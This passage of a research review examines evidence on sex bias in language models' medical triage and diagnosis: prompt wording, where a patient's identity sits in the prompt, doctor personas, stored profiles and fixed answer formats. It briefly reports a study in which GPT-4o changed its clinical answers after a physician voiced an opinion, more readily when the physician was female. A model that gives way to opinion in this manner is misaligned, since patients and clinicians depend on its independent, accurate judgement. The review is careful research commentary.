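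Horiuchi and colleagues chose not to correct because their study was exploratory and a strict correction might have hidden real differences. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the bias as a result. Their choice is fair for a search whose findings others will check, but uncorrected results are a poor basis for concluding that a prompt reduces bias, because the ten differences under the basic prompt may not have been biases at all.

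Ten significant results under one prompt and none under the other still look like a pattern. If the 96 comparisons under each prompt were independent, chance would produce ten or more significant results only about 2% of the time, and it would produce none less than 1% of the time.

But the comparisons overlap heavily. Under the basic prompt, Gemini diagnosed 28.9% of the image cases correctly when the patient was a Hispanic woman, its highest score on images. That score accounts for three of the ten significant results, because the study compared Hispanic women with White women, Black women and Hispanic men. GPT-5's low score for Black women accounts for two more. A single score that is high or low by chance can therefore produce several significant results, which makes both high counts and counts of zero more common than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

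A rough way to allow for this is to count each combination of model and input type once. The basic prompt then has significant results in four of six combinations, and the chain-of-thought prompt in none. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and more often when the two prompts are chosen afterwards as the most different of three, as they were here. The pattern justifies a follow-up study, but not a change to a hospital's prompt.

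### Measuring whether a prompt changes the gap

Even a corrected count would have another weakness, because it would record only whether each gap passed a threshold, not how large the gap was. When Claude read images under the basic prompt, it was 2.1 points more accurate for Hispanic women than for Hispanic men, and this counted as a significant difference (p = 0.03). When Gemini read descriptions under the chain-of-thought prompt, it was 2.8 points less accurate for White women than for White men, but this larger gap did not count (p = 0.08).

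The averages in the table avoid this problem, and they show little benefit from step-by-step reasoning. The typical gap was 0.9 points under chain-of-thought and 1.0 under the basic prompt. The prompt with no significant results also had the largest average difference against women, at 0.4 points, though this is small and may be due to chance.

A direct test would put the patient's sex and the prompt into the same statistical model:

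log odds of a correct diagnosis = a + b × female + c × CoT + d × (female × CoT)

Here "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "CoT" is 1 for the chain-of-thought prompt and 0 for the basic one. The gap between the sexes is b under the basic prompt and b + d under chain-of-thought, so d, called an interaction, measures how much the prompt changes the gap. In their eating-disorder study, McCalla and colleagues tested an interaction between sex and ethnicity. They found that the models diagnosed anorexia less often in women than in men among White, Asian and Black patients, but more often in women among Latine patients.

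The published odds ratios allow a rough test of whether the sex gap differs between the two prompts. An odds ratio here is the odds of a correct diagnosis for women divided by the odds for men. When Claude read images from Hispanic patients, the ratio was 1.12 with the basic prompt and 1.01 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.13 if the two estimates are independent.

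For Gemini's image readings of Hispanic patients, the same calculation gives about 0.02, so the prompt may have had an effect there. But a gap remained, as a lead of 3.1 points for women became a lead of 1.6 points for men. Both examples also overstate the prompt's effect, because their gaps were unusually large under the basic prompt, and such gaps tend to shrink on a second measurement whatever the prompt. A fair test would include all 24 gaps.

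Even an interaction test can miss answers that flip when the patient's sex changes, because the flips can cancel out and leave accuracy equal. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of clinical models, treats accuracy and stability under demographic changes as separate properties. Horiuchi and colleagues have the data to measure both, and could calculate a flip rate using the three repeats of each version as the baseline for noise.

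The instruction "Please think step by step" may also have had little effect because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash normally reason before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. This would fit with their unchanged accuracy.

### Earlier tests with journal cases

*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) reports how accuracy changed with the prompt for each sex. The researchers wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of multiple-choice cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, a series of difficult cases in an American medical journal. They compared a plain question with a prompt that added a fairness instruction and a prompt that added both that instruction and step-by-step reasoning. The models are now old, and all ran at temperature 0.

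The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the plain question. The last column is the women's change minus the men's under the combined prompt.

| Model | Fairness instruction: men / women | Fairness and step-by-step: men / women | Women's change minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −3.8 / −3.9 | +1.7 / −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.5 / −0.1 | −1.4 / −1.4 | 0.0 |
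| Gemini | −0.3 / +0.4 | +2.1 / +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 | −0.5 / −2.1 | −0.4 / −2.1 | −1.8 |

With the combined prompt, three of the four models became less accurate for women relative to men, and the fourth didn't change. The table gives no margins of error, so these shifts could be due to chance. Whether they made the models less fair also depends on which sex each model was more accurate for under the plain question. The results don't support the idea that step-by-step reasoning closes the gap. In Llama 3, nearly all of the shift appeared with the fairness instruction alone.

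Benkirane and colleagues also found that a sex gap in accuracy can depend on what else is in the record. GPT-3.5 was one point more accurate for women than for men when the cases stated the patient's sex but not their ethnicity, and about three points more accurate for men when the cases stated both. If this holds for newer models, an app that starts adding ethnicity from a patient's account could change the gap in its model's accuracy between women and men.

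The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, training it further on examples of the task with a balanced mix of patients. A hospital could have done the same, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. The gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0, but differences by ethnicity grew, which a check for sex bias alone would have missed. Compared with cases that gave no ethnicity, accuracy for Arab patients went from 1.0 point lower to 5.5 points higher, and accuracy for Black patients went from 2.5 points higher to 2.4 points lower.

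*Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) reports a much larger sex bias. This small study compared six prompt styles on three reasoning models. It reports gender bias in six of 15 cardiovascular scenarios, with the models recommending heart tests later for women than for men with identical risks.

The study's design doesn't seem able to produce that figure. It used five cases, and the only one about chest pain describes a 45-year-old man, with no female version listed. Testing three models with six prompts would also give 18 answers to that case, not 15. The study ran each combination only once, and the clinicians who rated the answers had no set criteria for noting possible bias.

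Other percentages are also hard to reconcile with the study's design. Esmaeilzadeh reports critical safety problems in 16.2% of answers to a plain prompt and 8.9% of answers to one that put safety first, but each prompt produced 15 answers, and neither percentage gives a whole number of answers out of 15. The six-in-15 figure should not count as evidence of sex bias, and the paper does not break it down by prompt.

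### Checking the reasoning

Horiuchi and colleagues see a second advantage in step-by-step prompts because clinicians can read the reasoning and catch bias in it. That would work only if the bias is visible in the reasoning for a single patient.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-4.1's reasoning changes with the patient's pronouns. They took 2,000 medical questions and made three versions of each, one with the original pronouns, one with "he" and "she" swapped, and one with "they". Physicians marked the decisive findings in each question, about 12 on average, and the team made further copies that each left out one finding. This gave about 23,000 questions per set of pronouns.

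Software then scored how similar in meaning the model's explanations were, with a maximum score of 1. The average was 0.84 between the original and swapped versions and 0.86 between the original and "they" versions. For the swapped versions, the lowest 5% of scores were below about 0.73. The team read 200 pairs with scores near that level for each comparison. In some pairs, GPT-4.1's explanations emphasized different symptoms, put the steps in a different order, or differed in which parts of the work-up they included. In others, only the tone differed.

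These scores can't show how much of the variation comes from the pronouns, because the study has no baseline from sending the same question twice. The software may also score two explanations as less similar just because one contains "she" and the other "he". A language model made the swaps, so some questions may have changed in ways other than their pronouns.

The kinds of difference Ghosh and colleagues describe would still be hard to catch in practice. A doctor who reads that a woman's nausea suggests a stomach problem can judge whether the argument is sound, but can't see that the model would have stressed the chest tightness if the patient had been a man. Finding that out requires a counterfactual pair, two versions of the same case that differ only in the patient's sex. The study didn't compare prompts either, so it doesn't show whether asking for steps makes reasoning more or less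 stable.

### Why the results conflict

The idea that step-by-step reasoning reduces gender bias comes largely from a simple counting task. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Kaneko, Bollegala and colleagues (2024) gave 23 models lists of words and asked how many were definitely female, or definitely male. Some lists contained only words such as "queen" and "king". Others added occupations such as "nurse", which a biased model might count as female. The bias score was the drop in accuracy when the occupations were added.

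For the largest Llama 2 model, the score for counting female words was 20.5 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut it to 1.8, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes left it at 20.6. The steps work here because the error comes from counting words like "nurse" as female when they are not, and going through the list makes the model decide on each word.

Triage has no equivalent step. A patient's sex can affect how a model judges any of the four steps in the Boston prompt. Young and Matthews regard their result as a failure specific to clinical triage, in contrast to the finding by Kaneko and colleagues, but more recent work suggests step-by-step prompts are unreliable outside medicine too.

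In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on four sets of questions about gender stereotypes. Each question had a stereotyped answer, an opposite answer and an option such as "cannot be determined", which was always correct. On BBQ, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for a small Llama model and from 64% to 95% for a small Mistral model. On questions about gender and social class, it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

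Pearman and colleagues also classified more than 27,000 chains of reasoning by the behaviour they contained. The only behaviour linked to correct answers was noticing that the question didn't give enough information. Logical reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. If step-by-step prompts reduce bias mainly by leading models to abstain, they can't be expected to help in the Boston or Osaka tests, where the model had to commit to a rating or a diagnosis.

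The choice of measure may explain some of the conflict between those two studies, since longer answers can add noise to a flip rate. But the net gap between women and men also widened under chain-of-thought in four of the five models in the Boston study. It reached 8.6 points for DeepSeek, compared with an average of about one point in the radiology study.

The models and prompts also differed. Young and Matthews chose models that do not reason unless asked, so their prompt probably changed how the models worked far more than the Osaka prompt did. Their prompt also prescribed four steps, while the Osaka prompt let the model choose its own. No study has run both wordings on the same models and cases, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

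Part of the harm from step-by-step prompts in triage may also come from the records used to measure it. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without a step-by-step prompt on three sets of cases. With the prompt, agreement fell from 0.562 to 0.386 on a larger set of the Boston records than they used for their bias test. Agreement was nearly unchanged on records from a Korean hospital, at 0.599 without the prompt and 0.598 with it, and fell slightly on teaching cases from the official triage handbook, from 0.923 to 0.909.

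The Boston ratings are nurses' first assessments, made under time pressure, whereas a panel of experts decided the Korean ratings afterwards. A model that reasons at length may therefore disagree with the Boston nurses without being wrong about the patient. That would make the loss of agreement less worrying, but not the wider gap between women and men, which is measured without the nurses' ratings.

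## Experiments that place an identity in the system message

A system message can also give both the model and its user an identity. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how models respond to patients' preferences, used a message that describes the model as "a clinical decision support assistant used by a physician during a patient encounter". The rest of the message is about behaviour, such as basing advice on evidence and taking the patient's values into account.

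The study used the same system message in all its baseline trials, so it can't show whether either identity affected the answers. A hospital that writes "you are a doctor" or passes on a patient's stored profile needs to know whether doing so changes how the model treats women and men. Instructions about behaviour, such as the fairness prompt in the Boston triage study, are a separate setting.

### Telling the model that it is a female or male doctor

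Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told six models that they were a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. The researchers used 117 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replacing each image with a written description that experts had checked. For each case, the models chose one of five diagnoses. They also said whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis and, in a separate prompt, whether it was necessary.

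The doctor persona's gender rarely changed whether the diagnosis was right. All three personas were right, or all three were wrong, in 91% of cases for Phi-4-mini, the least consistent model, and in 97% for GPT-4.1, the most consistent. This measure overstates the consistency of weaker models, because it counts a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another as consistent. Gemma-2-2B, for example, was wrong more than half the time. The experiment also excluded all hard cases, where the persona's gender might matter more.

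Judgements about whether the patient's gender was relevant shifted much more. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer under all three personas in 59% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81%. Only GPT-4.1 exceeded 90%. Answers on whether gender was necessary were more consistent. Most models gave the same answer in over 95% of cases, and Llama did so in 79%.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. If a model answered "relevant" at random 16% of the time on every case, whatever its persona, three answers would all agree only about 60% of the time, close to Llama's figure. Liu and colleagues ran every prompt three times, so they could measure how often the same persona changes its answer, but they report only the agreement between personas. Some answers also contradict each other. With no gender specified, GPT-4.1 called the patient's gender necessary in 40% of the infectious-disease cases but relevant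 in only 20%, although anything necessary must also be relevant.

However, noise is unlikely to explain Llama's consistent lean. It rated the patient's gender as relevant, and as necessary, significantly more often when the system message made it a male doctor than a female doctor. In cardiology, it rated gender as relevant in 31% of cases as a male doctor and 23% as a female doctor, and as necessary in 15% and 0%, respectively. Those percentages fit a set of 13 cases, in which the differences would be one case for relevance and two for necessity.

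The paper's hypothetical example of the danger is a female persona that emphasizes a woman's heart risk and a male persona that attributes her chest pain to stress. The experiment did not test for this, and in contrast to the example, Llama's female persona was less likely than its male persona to consider the patient's gender. A model's statements about whether gender is relevant may also have little to do with how much the patient's gender affected its diagnosis.

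In *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gender of a doctor persona affected a model's diagnostic accuracy. They used the records of 12 real patients with Chagas disease and 12 with visceral leishmaniasis, all treated at a hospital in Petrolina, Brazil, where both parasitic infections occur. The prompt, in Portuguese, told the model to act as an infectious-disease specialist with more than 20 years of experience. Its two versions differed only in grammatical gender. *Médico* (doctor) became *médica*, and the words for "member" and "author" changed in the same way.

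In tests in July and August 2024, four models each received every case once under each persona and listed the five most likely diseases. The table shows how often the list included the correct disease.

| Model | Leishmaniasis: male / female persona | Chagas disease: male / female persona |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 83% / 92% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% / 83% | 42% / 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58% / 75% | 58% / 75% |
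| Meditron-70B | 17% / 25% | 17% / 17% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but 12 cases per disease could reveal only a large effect. For an exact test to find a significant difference, at least six of the 12 answers would have had to switch between right and wrong, all in the same direction. Da Silva and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 cases per disease for a follow-up.

The female persona did at least as well in all eight comparisons, but the published case-by-case results raise doubts about the data. Under both personas, Mixtral's rankings of Chagas disease for 12 patients are identical to its rankings of leishmaniasis for the other 12, so one set is probably a copying error. For one patient, the paper's text and table also differ on which persona led Llama to list leishmaniasis. The apparent advantage of the female persona therefore needs a new test before anyone relies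 on it.

Neither study shows what happens when the persona is in the system message. The Brazilian team pasted it into the chat along with the case, and Liu and colleagues do not say where they put theirs. Neither team swapped the patient's sex, so their results address whether a doctor persona's gender changes the answers overall, but not whether it widens or narrows the gap between female and male patients. That effect is worth testing because the French triage model's gap came mostly from records by female nurses.

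### Moving the user's identity from one message to another

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared putting a description of the user in the system message ("You are talking to...") with putting it in the user's own message ("I am..."). They used 50 descriptions, covering race, politics, religion, union membership, health, sexuality and gender, and tested two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at temperature 0.

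In the first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user, and software scored how negative each description was. For every group described, the team took the range of scores across users:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description of group j written for user i. If the scores for descriptions of centrists ranged from 0.2 for one user to 0.7 for another, B would be 0.5. The team then averaged B over all the groups. The table shows how much larger that average was when the user's identity was in the system message rather than in the user's message.

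| Model | Increase in the average range |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

GPT-4o mini was the exception, with almost no difference between the two placements. Each company's larger model showed the larger effect. Hinting at the user's identity through habits and values, instead of naming it, halved the effect in both Claude models but produced a small effect (0.068) in GPT-4o mini.

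In the second experiment, the models ranked four candidates for a scarce resource in 40 scenarios. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings differed more from those given with no identity when the user's identity was in the system message than when it was in the user's message. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the candidates A, B, C, D when the user's message said "I am Black". When the system message gave that identity instead, it ranked them A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of Black American speech.

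The team compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four candidates make six pairs, and only B and C changed places, so tau for these two rankings is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

Both experiments are hard to interpret because the two messages differed in wording as well as position. Only the system message told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". When the system message described the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain economic inequality. When it described the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction. Users who introduced themselves as a socialist or a nationalist got almost the same neutral description. The extra instruction could account for much of this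 difference, because it might well have the same effect in the user's message. The study shows that the two configurations produce different answers, but not that position alone causes the difference.

The paper provides even less evidence about sex bias in medicine. The 50 descriptions include "woman", "man", "female" and "male", but their results appear only as shaded cells in charts, without effect sizes. A range across all 50 depends only on the two most extreme descriptions, which could both be political rather than related to sex. The tasks were also not clinical. Five of the 40 scenarios involved healthcare, but in these the model had to ration things such as vaccination slots and transplants, not diagnose or triage anyone. The identity described the user, and the candidates had no stated sex.

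Neumann and colleagues also point out that users can't see where such effects come from, because they see none of the layered instructions, and that each company usually sees only its own layer. If a line in the system message led to worse advice for a woman, she couldn't discover this by rereading her conversation, and a hospital that had bought the app from another company might not be able to discover it either. In a survey of 109 users for *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), most wanted to know about such instructions and have some control over them. Users consistently put the values of privacy and freedom from bias first.

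### Stored profiles

In OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real ChatGPT requests with typically female and typically male names stored for the user. The name came either from Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes, or from Memory, notes that ChatGPT saves from earlier conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful gender stereotype. To cancel out random variation, the team subtracted the pairs in which the difference ran opposite to the stereotype.

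The net rate was below 0.1% of randomly chosen chats, and the quality of the answers did not differ significantly between women and men. But across 66 common tasks in GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as frequent when the name was in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions. The same model showed almost no effect of placement in the experiment by Neumann and colleagues, so a model that shows little effect in one placement test can still respond differently to two ways of storing the same fact.

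These rates can't be used to estimate sex bias in triage. Health was one of the nine subject areas, but the stereotypes were most frequent in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. A search for stereotypes could also miss a less urgent rating given to a woman if the judging model didn't classify it as stereotypical.

In a hospital, the stored profile may belong to a clinician instead of a patient. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested how often GPT-4o changed its answer after a physician gave an opinion. It did so 7.6% of the time when the physician was female, 7.5% when non-binary and 5.0% when male. A correct opinion from a woman raised the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 for a man, but a wrong one lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a man. The experiment does not explain the difference, but it suggests that hospitals that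 give the model staff profiles should test their effect too.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a health app with patient profiles, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They combined 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care, and required a yes-or-no answer. Before the question, they added a line in the style of a saved memory that either described the user, for instance as a Black male, or gave a first name typical of a demographic group. In another version, the question followed a real earlier conversation by someone from that group. They tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and two small open models. They also ran the experiment with questions about salaries and legal rights.

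The direction of the gender gap depended on how the prompt indicated the user's gender. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, answers favoured women with at least one kind of cue and men with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Since only one combination lacked a reversal, at least two of the three models must have shown one in their health answers. Some reversals may be tiny, because with hundreds of thousands of prompts per cue, even a very small gap can be statistically clear. Still, the results of an audit that gives patients female and male names can't be assumed to hold for an app that inserts the word "female".

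The cues also changed how often the model recommended care. In a smaller check on 150 health questions, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" between 72% and 92% of the time, depending on which of eight cue conditions it received. Repeated runs of any one condition varied far less, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. The conditions included African American dialect and no cue at all, so the range does not measure the effect of a profile line alone. It still suggests that a hospital should compare its app's advice with and without the profile, for other groups as well as for women and men.

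*Beyond Accuracy* made a similar comparison on clinical questions with six demographic prefixes. Adding a prefix changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers overall. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model, several of the prefixes each changed more than 60% of answers. In MedGemma, the most stable model on average, 47 of the 68 changes that the researchers could classify by direction were towards more aggressive care. These figures compare answers with a prefix to answers without one, so they combine the effect of the identity with the effect of adding any line.

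### The experiment that would settle the question

Tonneau and colleagues always put the profile line before the user's question and did not test it in the system message. No published clinical study appears to have compared these two positions for the patient's sex while keeping everything else the same. Apps can insert a stored profile in either place, so developers are choosing between them without evidence of how the choice affects women and men.

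A suitable experiment would start with counterfactual pairs in which sex should not affect the answer. Researchers would put the same sentence, such as "The patient is a 54-year-old woman", at the end of the system message in one condition and at the start of the user's message in the other. The instructions, symptoms and answer format would stay the same. This would avoid the problem in *Position is Power*, where the wording changed along with the position. Researchers would send every version at least twice to measure how much the answers vary between runs.

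The result to report is a difference between two net gaps, calculated as in the Boston triage study:

effect of placement = net gap with sex in the system message − net gap with sex in the user's message

A study would need roughly 4,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect at the 5% significance level, if 12% of pairs flipped in each condition, as they did for DeepSeek under the baseline prompt. The Boston researchers have already built 9,346 pairs, so the experiment would mainly require new model runs. It would have to cover several models, because the effect of placement may vary as widely between models in triage as it did in the descriptions of social groups.

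Experiments should also include a condition in which the profile and the user's message disagree. For example, a woman with chest pain might use her husband's account, so that the system message describes a 58-year-old man while she writes that she is a 54-year-old woman. Developers train models to give the system message priority over the user's message, which is sensible for rules but could be dangerous for facts about a patient. In the French triage experiment, contradictory records changed the ratings more often than a complete swap of the patient's sex did. Researchers could count how often the model follows the profile, follows the patient or asks which is correct, and check whether the urgency of its advice changes.

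Researchers could also use the same pairs to test whether a doctor persona that leaves overall accuracy unchanged still shifts errors from patients of one sex to patients of the other. They would describe the doctor in the system message as female, male or of unspecified sex, and calculate the net gap between female and male patients for each version.

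## Triage and treatment tests with fixed answer fields

An answer format can require several fields, such as a diagnosis, an urgency level and a recommended action. The model writes these fields in order and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. If the diagnosis comes first and depends on the patient's sex, it could lead the model to assign different urgency levels to a woman and a man with the same symptoms.

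### One headache case in three models

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three models on one patient message. The message described two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes, which can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. It had seven versions. The last sentence gave the patient's age and sex in six of them and only the age in the other. Each model answered each version 30 times at temperature 0.3.

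The system message required six fields: diagnosis, severity from 1 to 10, urgency, action, tests and reasoning. For the action, the model could choose the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often it chose the emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
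| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All three models sent men to the emergency room more often than women when the patient was 25, but none did when the patient was 65. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the patient's sex. For example, Claude always sent the 38-year-old woman to the emergency room, while Gemini never did.

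The gaps for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini at age 25 are too large to be explained by run-to-run noise. Gemini's gap at that age is less certain. Wong's abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for all three models, but the paper's table gives 0.011 for Gemini. That is still below Wong's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons. After correcting for all nine comparisons in the table, Gemini's gap at 25 would no longer be significant, though its gap at 38 would be.

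The low temperature may have widened these gaps. If the action were a single choice, Claude's 97% and 7% would become about 73% and 31% at temperature 1 under the odds rule. This estimate is rough because the model writes a diagnosis before the action.

### From diagnosis to urgency

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it through outpatient clinics, whereas a possible brain tumour calls for an urgent scan. In this explanation, which Wong calls diagnostic substitution, the models diagnose young women with IIH and therefore choose a doctor's appointment. This would explain why the gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare.

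Wong searched the diagnosis field for words that indicate IIH or a mass, such as "tumor" or "lesion". These are the results for 25-year-olds:

| Model | IIH named: women / men | Mass mentioned: women / men | Emergency room: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% / 77% | 87% / 97% | 0% / 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 100% | not reported / 97% | 7% / 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% / 53% | 0% / 33% | 7% / 67% |

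Gemini's answers fit the account best. It named IIH in every answer for women of 25 and 38 and never sent them to the emergency room. In seven of the 30 answers for 25-year-old men, it gave a more general diagnosis of raised pressure. It also sent seven of these men to the emergency room, but Wong doesn't report whether they were the same seven. The diagnosis can't fully explain the referrals, though, because at 38 Gemini gave 22 men the general diagnosis and sent only ten men to the emergency room. Mentioning a possible mass wasn't enough to prompt a referral either, since 26 of the 30 answers for 25-year-old women mentioned one and none sent the patient to the emergency room.

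Claude named idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) for every 25-year-old of either sex, so it didn't substitute one diagnosis for another. For the men it nearly always added a possible mass, and Wong believes this addition triggered the emergency referrals. That is plausible, but Wong doesn't report how often Claude added a mass for the women. Naming IIH also didn't lower the urgency for 38-year-old women. Claude named it for 26 of 30 and sent all 30 to the emergency room.

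This explanation is weakest for GPT-5.4-mini. The model sent 20 of the 25-year-old men to the emergency room but mentioned a mass for only ten. So it sent at least ten of the 20 men whose answers didn't mention a mass there, compared with two of 30 women. Wong attributes the remaining gap at age 38 to a similar shift in diagnosis, but the model mentioned a mass for five men and four women.

The patient's sex may therefore affect the action directly as well as through the diagnosis. Wong has published the raw answers, so anyone can check how often women and men with the same diagnosis got different actions. Making the model write the action before the diagnosis would be a stronger test. If the gap remained, the written diagnosis could not be its cause.

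Wong's order also puts the reasoning last, after the diagnosis and action. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a study of mathematical problems, found that fixed formats harm performance when models must fill them in before they finish reasoning. Performance recovered whenever the model could reason freely first. A triage service could let the model reason first too, but it would have to measure the effect on sex bias, because step-by-step prompts widened the gap between women and men for most models in the Boston triage study.

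### Leaving out the patient's sex

At 38, omitting the patient's sex affected the models differently. Gemini sent five of 30 such patients (17%) to the emergency room. This rate was between its rates for women and men, but the sample is too small to distinguish it clearly from either. Gemini named IIH in 28 of 30 answers, compared with 30 for women and 8 for men. Omitting sex might therefore have narrowed Gemini's gap partly by reducing emergency room referrals for men.

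GPT-5.4-mini sent every patient of unstated sex to the emergency room, compared with 73% of women and 93% of men. Hiding the patient's sex would therefore have raised the urgency for women in this case. Wong concludes that both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude default to high urgency when they don't know the patient's sex. Claude's result can't show this, because Claude sent all the 38-year-olds to the emergency room, whether or not their sex was stated. Wong did not test 25-year-olds of unstated sex, although the gaps were largest at that age.

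### Whether the gap is a clinical error

Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever their cause, partly because IIH can permanently damage sight. If so, the less urgent answers for young women are dangerous, and so are the less urgent answers Gemini gave for 77% of the 25-year-old men. However, no clinician judged the case, and Wong acknowledges that the study can't establish whether the men's or the women's referral rate is closer to correct.

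Limiting the answer to three actions may have exaggerated the difference. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers for women called for "urgent evaluation" or similar, but the format had no option for seeing a doctor the same day. A model that rated the woman's case only slightly less urgent than the man's could have recommended different actions for them. The severity scores, which averaged between 7 and 9 in every condition, fit this explanation. The separate urgency field could help test it, but Wong doesn't report its results by sex.

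The study tested only one set of symptoms, so its 30 repeats show how the models respond to this message, not how they respond to women in general. It also used only one format, a single reply in fixed fields. Wong suggests that this format may widen the gap, because the model can't ask questions and the patient's sex becomes its strongest clue. Testing this would require running the same message in another format.

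### A dental audit with ten fields

A much larger study recorded how each field of the answer changed. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave three models 705 whole-mouth X-rays, each with the same short history of a 42-year-old with three weeks of intermittent tooth pain. They sent each image to each model twelve times, once with each of ten combinations of race and sex, once with both marked "Not stated", and once without those two lines. At temperature 0, this produced 25,380 assessments.

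When the prompt stated the patient's race and sex instead of "Not stated", GPT-5.4 changed its confidence score in 45.6% of comparisons but its urgency rating in only 0.2%. A hospital that checked only urgency would see almost no effect, but the changes in confidence could matter if it used that score to decide which cases a dentist reviews.

The team never sent the same prompt twice, so the study has no direct measure of noise. The closest substitute is to compare prompts that list race and sex as "Not stated" with prompts that omit those lines, since neither version tells the model the patient's race or sex. In the table, the first figure is the share of answers that changed when the prompt stated race and sex. The second, calculated from the study's counts, is the share that changed when the "Not stated" lines were removed.

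| Field | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasiveness of treatment | 3.8% / 5.2% | 8.2% / 11.1% | 1.9% / 2.3% |
| Urgency | 3.2% / 4.3% | 0.2% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Pain management | 0.4% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Prognosis | 4.6% / 6.0% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 6.2% / 5.2% |
| Confidence | 5.0% / 6.5% | 45.6% / 52.3% | 9.7% / 9.2% |

The two figures are close in almost every cell, and for GPT-5.4's confidence the second is larger. Most of the changes could therefore come from noise or from editing the prompt at all. The 45.6% figure is not evidence that GPT-5.4 treats patients differently by race or sex.

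The average difference between female and male patients, like the net gap, is better evidence of sex bias than how often answers change. GPT-5.4's answers changed most often, but it showed no significant sex effect in any of the five fields. Claude gave women a slightly better prognosis, by 0.043 of a level on a five-level scale, and slightly less invasive treatment, by 0.010 of a level. Gemini also gave women less invasive treatment (0.015), but a slightly worse prognosis (0.014). Claude's prognosis effect, the largest of these, is equivalent to moving about one image in 23 by one level.

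The study can't show whether these differences harmed women, because it had no correct answers for treatment or prognosis. The models also disagreed about the images. With race and sex marked "Not stated", Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed an impacted tooth in about 85% of cases, while Claude did so in fewer than 3%.

The fixed history also limited how much some fields could change. Every patient had the same mild complaint, and Claude recommended root-canal or similar treatment for 97% of the images. Its diagnosis changed in 14.1% of comparisons but its treatment plan changed in only 2.0%, so a different diagnosis usually led to the same treatment. In Wong's headache case, by contrast, Claude named the same condition for young women and men but chose different actions, so an audit has to record both the diagnosis and the action.

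The format also had a field for declining to judge an image. Only GPT-5.4 used it, in 2.7% of its answers, and at nearly the same rate for women and men. It declined most often on images where dental experts had marked no disease.

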